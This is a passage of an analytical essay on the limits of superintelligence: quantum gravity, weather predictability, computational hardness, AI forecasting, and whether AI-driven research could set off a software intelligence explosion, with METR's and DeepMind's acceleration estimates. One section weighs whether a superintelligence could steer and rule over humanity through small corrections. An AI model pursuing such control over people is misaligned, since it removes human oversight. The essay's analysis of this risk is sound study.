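Physicists can also treat gravity like the other forces, as an exchange of particles called gravitons. This works well at low energies and gives a quantum correction to Newton's law. For two masses a metre apart, the correction is about 3 parts in 10^70, far smaller than the relativistic correction for the falling apple. But the corrections grow with energy, and near a certain energy they all become equally important. There are infinitely many corrections, and each brings in new constants that nobody can calculate, so physicists can no longer use the method to predict anything. They therefore want a deeper theory for the centres of black holes and the first instant of the universe.

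The energy at which this happens is the Planck energy:

E_P = √(ħc⁵ ÷ G) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 GeV

Here ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects, and a GeV is a billion electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in the world, produces collisions of about 1.4 × 10^4 GeV. The Planck energy is nearly 10^15 times higher. Hawking's figures from 1980 gave a ratio of 10^18, so the gap has shrunk by a factor of about 1,000 since then.

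A collider of the same design would need a ring about 400 light years in radius, and light would take some 2,500 years to go round it. A cleverer design should reduce the size. Over short distances, physicists have accelerated electrons on waves in ionised gas, gaining up to roughly 100 GeV per metre. If a superintelligence could sustain that rate over any distance, each of two colliding beams would need an accelerator about 6 × 10^16 metres long, or a little over six light years. That is much smaller than the ring, but still longer than the distance to the nearest star.

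### Why consistency may leave several theories standing

A theory of quantum gravity must be free of contradictions and agree with general relativity and quantum theory wherever people have tested them. These requirements rule out almost every theory anyone writes down. But a consistent theory can still describe the wrong universe. Gravity that weakened with the cube of the distance would be mathematically consistent, but planets would have no stable orbits.

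The best-known candidates are string theory, in which particles are vibrations of tiny strings, and loop quantum gravity, in which space is made of grains. Farmer (2026) argues in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that physicists lack the evidence to choose between such frameworks, and that an AI could easily add another. This is another case of underdetermination, like the two-headed coin and the coin with the hidden weight.

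String theory alone has a version of this problem. Its equations need extra dimensions, which can curl up in about 10^500 ways, each giving a universe with its own particles and constants. Suppose physicists measured all of the Standard Model's roughly 26 constants to ten digits, which is much better than they can do for most of them. If the possible universes were spread evenly, those 260 digits would cut 10^500 down to 10^240. The density of dark energy, which is some 10^120 times smaller than a simple estimate suggests, would cut that to about 10^120. The remaining universes would all match everything physicists had measured, but could still differ in what happens at higher energies. The even spread is an assumption, so this is only a rough illustration of how far measurement could fall short.

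On November 25th a young Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI published a 54-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. He had worked out several of its calculations and proofs with Astra over months. OpenAI executives publicly congratulated him. Other physicists who read the paper objected that it postponed or assumed the hardest steps, such as showing that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity. Woit declined to read it, saying he had seen thousands of quantum gravity papers make similar claims that didn't work out.

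A proof checker can't settle a dispute like that. Daniel Harlow of MIT, quoted by 虎嗅网, says nobody can hand you a Lean certificate for the theory of quantum gravity. By the time he knows what to calculate, he says, he may have done 95% of the work. Experts also have more and more to read. From January to October, physicists submitted about 30% more high-energy theory papers than in the same months of 2025. In the previous twenty years, the number had never grown by more than 8% in a year.

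Kevin Goldstein, a theorist in Johannesburg, told Head Topics that the best theoretical physicists will probably be machines within five years. He still thinks a unified theory is highly unlikely in the near future, because people can't easily do experiments at the energies that matter.

### How AI could still make progress

The optimists' best hope is that requiring a theory to be consistent rules out more theories than it seems to. In the 1970s physicists calculated that without some new particle or force, the theory of the weak force would give probabilities greater than 1 for certain collisions at around a thousand GeV. Such probabilities are impossible, so physicists knew decades in advance that something new had to exist. The Large Hadron Collider found the missing particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012. An AI that can finish a proof of over a thousand pages would be very good at finding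 contradictions of this kind, and it might eliminate every theory of quantum gravity except one.

The Higgs also shows the method's limits. Physicists could infer from consistency that something new had to exist, but not what it was. A rival idea called technicolor used a new strong force instead, and physicists needed data from the collider to decide between the two.

Some string theorists think they are close to showing that theirs is the only possible theory. Woit's *This Week's Hype* discusses work by Cheung and colleagues, who derive string theory from a few assumptions about how particles scatter, including that scattering becomes extremely weak at high energies. Woit admits that he had only looked at the paper quickly, but he objects that no observed particles are known to behave as the assumptions require. He thinks the theorists chose these assumptions because string theory has those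 properties. A similar objection applies when a neural network recovers Newton's law after its designers have built in half of Newton's mechanics. A machine might well find a proof that string theory is the only possibility, and that would be a great achievement, but the proof would be only as believable as its assumptions about energies that nobody has explored.

Old data might help to test such assumptions, as the records of Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. Some ideas about quantum gravity imply that light of very high energy travels slightly slower than other light, by a fraction of about E/E_P. The fraction is tiny, but the delay builds up over a long journey. On 10 May 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had been on its way for about 7.3 billion years, including one photon of 31 GeV. For that photon,

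delay ≈ (31 ÷ 1.2 × 10^19) × 7.3 billion years ≈ 0.6 seconds

The expansion of the universe raises this to about 1.1 seconds. The photon arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the burst began, so the Fermi team could reject the simplest version of the idea. Astronomers had used a telescope for exploding stars to test physics at the Planck energy. A superintelligence could search every archive for effects like this one, and it might find something that people missed. But it could only find effects that exist, and many theories of quantum gravity predict no such delay.

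AI can also design new instruments. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs for gravitational-wave detectors that a search algorithm had found. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime, and existing detectors pick them up by comparing laser beams in arms several kilometres long. The algorithm tried arrangements of lasers and mirrors that human designers had never considered. In simulations, the best design would let astronomers survey up to 50 times the volume of space by seeing about 3.7 times as far, but a detector would still have to be funded and built.

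Other experiments might fit on a table. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed putting two tiny masses side by side, each in a superposition of two positions. If gravity obeys quantum theory, it should entangle them, meaning that measurements on the two would match in ways that no classical influence can produce. The effect depends on a phase, which for masses m a distance d apart after a time t is

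G × m² × t ÷ (ħ × d)

With two masses of 10^-14 kg, 0.2 mm apart for 2.5 seconds, this comes to about 0.8 radians. That would be easy to measure if anyone could put such masses into a superposition, but each is about 35 million times as heavy as the clusters of sodium atoms that physicists had put into one by 2025. Stray electric forces would also have to stay weaker than gravity, which is hard to achieve between objects so close together. These are engineering problems, and a very intelligent machine might solve them quickly.

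Such an experiment wouldn't need a collider, and it could refute theories in which gravity isn't quantum. However, string theory and loop quantum gravity should both lead to entanglement, so the experiment probably couldn't distinguish between them. In its first years of work on physics, a superintelligence seems most likely to make fast progress on whatever people can test and to greatly shorten the list of candidate theories for the rest.

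### What a final theory would be good for

Even if a machine found the right theory, daily life wouldn't change much, according to an argument the physicist Sean Carroll has made since 2010. He says physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, which are the Standard Model together with general relativity in weak gravity. He doesn't claim that people can predict everything that follows from those laws, such as the weather.

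Carroll assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework, then considers how an unknown influence on ordinary matter could have escaped detection. One possibility is a new particle that can bounce off electrons. In quantum field theory, the same interaction also lets an electron and its antiparticle collide and produce the new particle. If the interaction were strong enough to matter in a living cell or a computer chip, accelerators would have made the particle by now, unless it were too heavy. A new long-range force would have shown up in laboratory tests of gravity. Torsion balance experiments have ruled out new forces as strong as gravity between ordinary objects down to distances of about a tenth of a millimetre.

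That leaves physics at energies too high to reach. Its effects at a low energy E typically shrink as

(E ÷ Λ)²

where Λ is the energy at which the new physics appears. Chemistry happens at around 10 electronvolts. If Λ is 10^13 electronvolts, about the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the effect is around one part in 10^24. If Λ is the Planck energy, it is around one part in 10^54. No chemist or engineer will ever notice either. On this argument, a superintelligence that wanted better drugs or engines would do much better to work out the consequences of the known laws.

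Physicists have badly underestimated how much remained to be discovered before. In 1894 Albert Michelson suggested that most of the underlying principles were firmly established and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron within the next three years. General relativity also looked useless for decades, but satellite navigation now depends on it. Clocks on GPS satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, and positions would drift by around 11 kilometres a day if engineers ignored this.

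Carroll answers the Michelson story by pointing out that nobody in 1894 had a theory that could estimate how much undiscovered physics might matter, whereas quantum field theory can. The effect that GPS uses is also enormous next to one part in 10^54. This argument is persuasive for everyday conditions, but technology can create conditions outside everyday life, as nuclear reactors have since 1894.

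There is at least one serious idea for how very deep physics could be useful. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole and perhaps 10^16 times the mass of a proton, far too heavy for any collider to make. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that in such theories a monopole would make protons fall apart on contact but remain unchanged itself, so it could destroy one proton after another. A machine with a few monopoles could turn ordinary matter almost entirely into energy, and would get over a hundred times as much from a kilogram of hydrogen as fusion does. Physicists have searched for monopoles in cosmic rays, moon rock and old mica, but have never found one.

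## Weather forecasting: known laws and limited prediction

If Carroll is right, physicists already know the laws behind everything in daily life, including the weather. The main equations of the atmosphere are over a century old. They apply Newton's laws of motion to air and add rules for heat, moisture and the conservation of mass. But no meteorologist can predict whether it will rain in Paris six weeks from today, and a superintelligence with the same equations might not be able to either.

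### How errors grow

A forecast starts from measurements, which always contain small errors. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that two almost identical states drift apart, roughly exponentially, until they are no more alike than the same date in two different years. If errors double every T days, a starting error e₀ becomes

error after t days = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the forecast is useless once the error reaches E, it lasts for

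t = T × log₂(E ÷ e₀)

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more accurate. Temperature and pressure stop being well defined long before that level of accuracy, because they are averages over molecules and the entire atmosphere has only about 10^44 of them.

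The real doubling time for forecast errors depends on the model and the size of the weather patterns. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 study, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. In two recent machine-learned models, errors double in about one day, so making the initial error a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by only about ten days.

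### Lorenz's finite horizon

Under the formula, someone who can measure precisely enough can still forecast any length of time ahead. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that this may not be true of the atmosphere. He proposed that some fluids follow deterministic laws, but that no possible observer could distinguish them from systems with real chance in them.

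Errors double faster in small eddies than in large ones. An unnoticed gust can alter a cloud within minutes, the cloud can alter a thunderstorm within hours, and the storm can alter the weather over a continent within days. *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) gives the example of observations accurate down to 10 km. Improving them to 5 km extends the forecast only a little, and improving them to 2.5 km extends it even less.

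In the kind of turbulence that gives a finite limit, an eddy of half the size turns over in about 0.63 of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that going from 10 km to 5 km adds one hour. Halving the scale forever then adds

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 hours

An observer with almost perfect instruments would gain less than three hours over one who sees nothing smaller than 10 km.

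The sum depends on how much energy the small eddies have. Leung explains in *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?* that Lorenz expected the limit on prediction to disappear if energy fell off steeply enough towards small scales. Small eddies would then turn over no faster than large ones, so each halving would add the same amount of time and the total would grow without end. Aircraft measurements suggest that energy in the real atmosphere falls off steeply at scales of many hundreds of kilometres and more gradually at smaller scales.

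Meteorologists widely accept a finite limit on forecasting, but they have criticised Lorenz's model for treating the air as a two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also found that errors in large weather patterns may often spoil a forecast before the smallest eddies do. Viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than a few millimetres, so the series ends. A machine that measured the air at that scale could start extending its forecasts again. It would need readings from about 5 × 10^27 cubic millimetres in the lowest ten kilometres alone, and its sensors would stir the air they were measuring.

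### What machine learning has changed

Traditional forecasting programs solve the equations step by step on a grid. The new models are neural networks that learn from decades of records how the weather at one moment leads to the weather a few hours later. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its WeatherNext model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this to roughly a decade of meteorological progress. An extra day greatly helps people who have to evacuate a city. The improvement also suggests that earlier forecasters were wasting some of the information they had, as Yudkowsky believes scientists generally do.

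Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to test how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and used the model to forecast the two weeks after each one. They then compared each forecast with the actual weather, made small changes to the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. At ten days, the average error fell by 86%, and all 732 forecasts improved greatly. For 61 of the starting times, they tuned the starting conditions against 32 days of weather instead. These forecasts were useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill until day 33.

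So the researchers chose the starting conditions with full knowledge of the weather they were trying to predict. They acknowledge this, and that they have no way to find such conditions in real time. They found that good starting conditions exist. Their changes to these conditions were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so the real atmosphere could plausibly have been in something like the tuned state. They also could not simply have stored the answer in the starting conditions, because they could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as there were in the month of weather they were matching.

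It's less clear what the tuning corrected. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the tuned data, which explains some of the difference, but much of the tuning probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used also divides the world into squares about 110 km wide at the equator, which is too coarse to include the small eddies in Lorenz's argument. They suggest that small eddies may matter less to large weather patterns than Lorenz thought, since their forecasts matched the real atmosphere and not just another run of the model. They may be right, but because the tuning used hindsight, it could also have compensated for whatever the small eddies did that month. Even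 if they are right, the limit on forecasts would move only from two weeks to about a month.

### Problems that take too long to compute

A machine can have all the information it needs to solve a problem and still lack the time to solve it. The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find a setting of the variables that meets every condition, if one exists.

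Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but 300 true-or-false variables have about 2 × 10^90 possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The best older methods guarantee an answer in roughly 1.307^n steps for n variables, or nearly 10^35 steps for 300. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need over two billion years. That is the worst case, and programs routinely solve industrial puzzles with far more variables because those puzzles have a helpful structure.

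Many problems in scheduling and design have the same difficulty, as do some in fundamental physics. In 2006 Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed that, in a simplified model of string theory's many possible universes, finding one with dark energy as weak as ours is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A machine could therefore have the right theory but still be unable to find our universe in it.

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check can also be solved quickly. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers relied on. It says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero, which is a stronger claim than a "no" to P versus NP.

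On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

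2^(O(n × log log n ÷ √log n))

Ignoring the constant factor that the O allows, the exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks as n grows, so it eventually drops below εn for any positive ε. But the fraction shrinks very slowly, from about 0.66 when n is 2^100 to about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI intends anyone to run its algorithm. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) worked with Claude to calculate when Anthropic's method would start to beat the older ones. For general 3-SAT, no known design of that type could beat them on problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, and the universe has only about 2^266 atoms. OpenAI's algorithm would need even larger problems to beat them.

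Many experts had trusted the hypothesis for 25 years, and it was refuted within weeks of AI systems becoming good enough to attack it. The puzzles people care about are still as slow to solve as before. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated. In the same interview, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. Brunner and colleagues show that most results built on the hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form if researchers instead assume a conjecture from 1990. That conjecture rules out running times like 2^(n^0.99), which are much faster than the new algorithms achieve.

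P versus NP remains open, because the running time of the new algorithms still grows much faster than any fixed power of n. A superintelligence might overcome some other supposed limits on computation, but a faster algorithm still wouldn't supply measurements of the atmosphere that nobody had made.

### Forecasting people and markets

To rule by foresight, a machine would have to predict what people will do, and AI has recently become good at this. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records at estimating the probability of events such as elections and wars. Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

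In late 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best general AI models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 points on its ForecastBench test, a gap it equated to about a year of AI progress. A specialised system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' on the same test. In February 2026, Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its profess forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that they would stay ahead until mid-2027. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence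 now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it.

Good Judgment, the superforecasters' firm, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The complaint is fair, though the firm has an interest in making it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) also objects that many of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that entrants are given the current market price. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, but neither they nor the superforecasters had reliably beaten that price.

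Some prediction-market traders still do very well. According to Hindustan Times, one AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. But a trader profits by knowing something the price doesn't yet reflect. Veniamin Veselovsky of the forecasting company Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that he expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. Prices would then reflect most of what such systems can work out, so each system would find it harder to profit from the others.

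The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and nobody has properly tested AI forecasts over several years. Better judgement can make forecasts accurate much further ahead, at least among humans. A 2015 study found that superforecasters did as well on events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters did on events 60 days away. But both human and AI forecasters have been poor at predicting AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI published its proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September.

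Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts. If a government predicts an uprising on Friday and fills the square with police, the rebels can come on Saturday instead. They could also choose the day by rolling a die, and then no intelligence, however great, could predict the date before the roll.

### Steering without long-range forecasts

A ruler may not need to know when an event will happen. Governments have long ruled without being able to predict harvests, and have stored grain in case of a bad one. A person can balance a broom on one hand by watching it and moving the hand, without knowing where the broom will be in a minute.

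The arithmetic that limits forecasts also shows why this works. Suppose departures from a ruler's plan double every two days and the ruler corrects them once a day. A departure grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, between corrections. If each correction removes half of it, 0.71 of the previous day's departure remains, and after a week it is below a tenth of its original size. Departures shrink as long as each correction removes more than about 29% of them. New disturbances keep arriving, but they no longer build up.

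Chaos can even make a system easier to steer. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed pushes can keep a chaotic system near a chosen path, because small changes in such a system have large effects. The limits on weather forecasting are therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence could not rule over humanity.

To steer events, a ruler does need to know what each action will cause, and AI forecasters have shown less skill at that. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead. A party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so its victory would predict hard times without causing them.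 To measure how well AI distinguishes prediction from causation, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. A ruler of real people could not replay decisions this way, and some mistakes, such as starting a nuclear war, could not be corrected afterward.

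## AI research done by AI: how fast capability could grow

Forecasters underestimated AI in 2026, perhaps partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, and people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly still rely on that argument.

In the current version of the argument, AI capability can grow without new hardware. AI models write much of a company's code, suggest changes to its training methods and help to test them. The changes that work go into the next model, which does the same jobs better or with less computing power. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the company can immediately run twice as many on the same chips. If this loop keeps accelerating without extra chips, researchers call it a software intelligence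 explosion.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A feedback loop can run forever without its growth rate rising. Money in a savings account at 3% earns interest on its interest, but it always takes about 23 years to double. AI research also tends to get harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the Oxford research group Forethought, examines when such a loop leads to accelerating growth. In the standard model, this depends on a single number, r.

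r is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Capability here means how much research the same chips can do. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. After each doubling of capability, the research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

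If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, done at twice the speed, so it arrives in 0.71 of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research at twice the speed, and therefore twice as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months:

| Doubling | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 24 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 48 |
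| 5th | 1.5 | 96 |
| Total | 16.9 | 186 |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as capable. They take just under 20 months if r is 2, and more than 500 years if r is 0.5. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months, so ten take five years.

With r at 2, the doublings keep getting shorter until the formula gives infinite capability after about 20.5 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then. Any given set of chips presumably has a best possible program, and r should fall as researchers get close to it. An explosion could therefore happen and still end after a few doublings.

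### Estimates of r and objections to them

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson looked at how much past research had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the size of the explosion in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They put the probability at about 60% that it will produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and at about 20% that it will produce more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, which came from adding chips as well as improving software, so software improvements alone would have to produce as much progress as both did together.

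To illustrate the scale, Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If software became a million times better, a company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden call their own model "extremely basic" and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that nobody has properly supported. He is replying mainly to other philosophers, including David Chalmers, who assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. How far intelligence could grow depends heavily on this assumption. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the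 fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will be more than about 21% above the original.

Thorstad expects shrinking gains for several reasons, one of which is that good ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

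This example is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times in the same forty-odd years. That makes r roughly 5, so each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of the result even though ideas got harder to find. Chip progress didn't become explosive because extra transistors couldn't do the work of extra chip designers, but better AI software might be able to do the work of extra AI researchers.

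His objection about intelligence itself is harder to answer. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. Doubling a machine's computing power may likewise make it only slightly better at research. Defenders of the explosion can reply that doubling software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, even if none is cleverer. But 1,000 copies of one researcher won't work 1,000 times as fast as one, since some steps have to wait for others and the copies may all have the same ideas.

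### Amdahl's formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of AI research became 1,000 times as fast, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9 times. Even infinite speed in that 90% would only raise this to 10, because the other 10% would take as long as before. A step that limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become, is called a bottleneck.

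The limit on the overall speedup rises as the slow part of the work shrinks. If 99% of the work becomes 1,000 times as fast and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole becomes about 91 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the difference between making AI software more efficient and making it more capable. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but they can still do only the tasks that AI can already do. More capable software also reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If a company only made its models more efficient, the speed of its human staff would soon limit its progress.

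That model leaves out other possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and the computing power needed to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models. A shortage of any of these could limit how much a better AI contributes to the next improvement.

### Thinking without more chips

The most disputed obstacle is computing power for experiments. Testing an idea about training usually requires training a model, which ties up chips. Davidson and Eth also consider the months it takes to train a large model from scratch, and think there may be ways around both problems. For instance, a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

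Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, adding only one soon stops helping. Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 times as many researchers but no more chips, and the two count equally to begin with. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, research effort rises about 266-fold if σ is 2, but only doubles if σ is ½.

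Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power had become much cheaper compared with salaries, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. From these figures, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about 2.6, which would make an explosion plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. If the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the best current model, each one has become more expensive, even though computing has become cheaper. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.1. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers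 could have set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The two estimates are very far apart, though both come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. As they acknowledge, this is almost the same as assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also doubt the first estimate, because if it were sound, allowing for model size shouldn't have changed the answer. So although their study gives good reason to think the question matters, it is very weak evidence for any particular answer.

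An AI could also get more out of its chips by choosing better experiments, which takes judgement about what is worth trying. In August, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a related task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, and found that they were still worse than people. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. But the researchers' preferences counted as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would have lost marks where it disagreed with them.

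### Anthropic's pace

The most detailed evidence about a whole company comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of AI. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

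METR's main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. After October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi admits that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

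METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, without that help Anthropic would have been moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was hard to tell exactly how much.

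In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Both figures could be right. If 52% of the company's work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, Amdahl's formula gives an overall factor of 1.9. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People with a fast assistant also take on jobs that wouldn't have been worth doing otherwise, and so feel more productive than they are. METR therefore asked separately about how fast people worked and how valuable the results were in a survey published in May (METR, 2026).

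Going by Anthropic's own figures, Claude seems mostly to have helped the company's researchers rather than replaced them. Since August, it had been leading 26% of the company's AI research and development and taking some part in over 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It found no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the result.

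We can't tell from any of this whether r is above 1. When a company first gives its staff capable AI assistants, research speeds up whatever the value of r, just as it would if the company hired a lot of people. If r is below 1, that boost fades as the remaining improvements get harder to find. We would need to see several more rounds of improvement to know whether r is above or below 1, and by then an explosion might be well under way.

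### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind seemed to find the opposite in October, when its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed work from a human. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. The company based its assessment partly on a survey of 12 senior staff.

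One of those measures was an index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. It had risen by 0.118 points a month since the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, which is about 30% faster. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a few months of data can easily be too little to detect a real change, so the result is compatible with no acceleration or a moderate one. The 30% is at the bottom of the range that METR thought possible for Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

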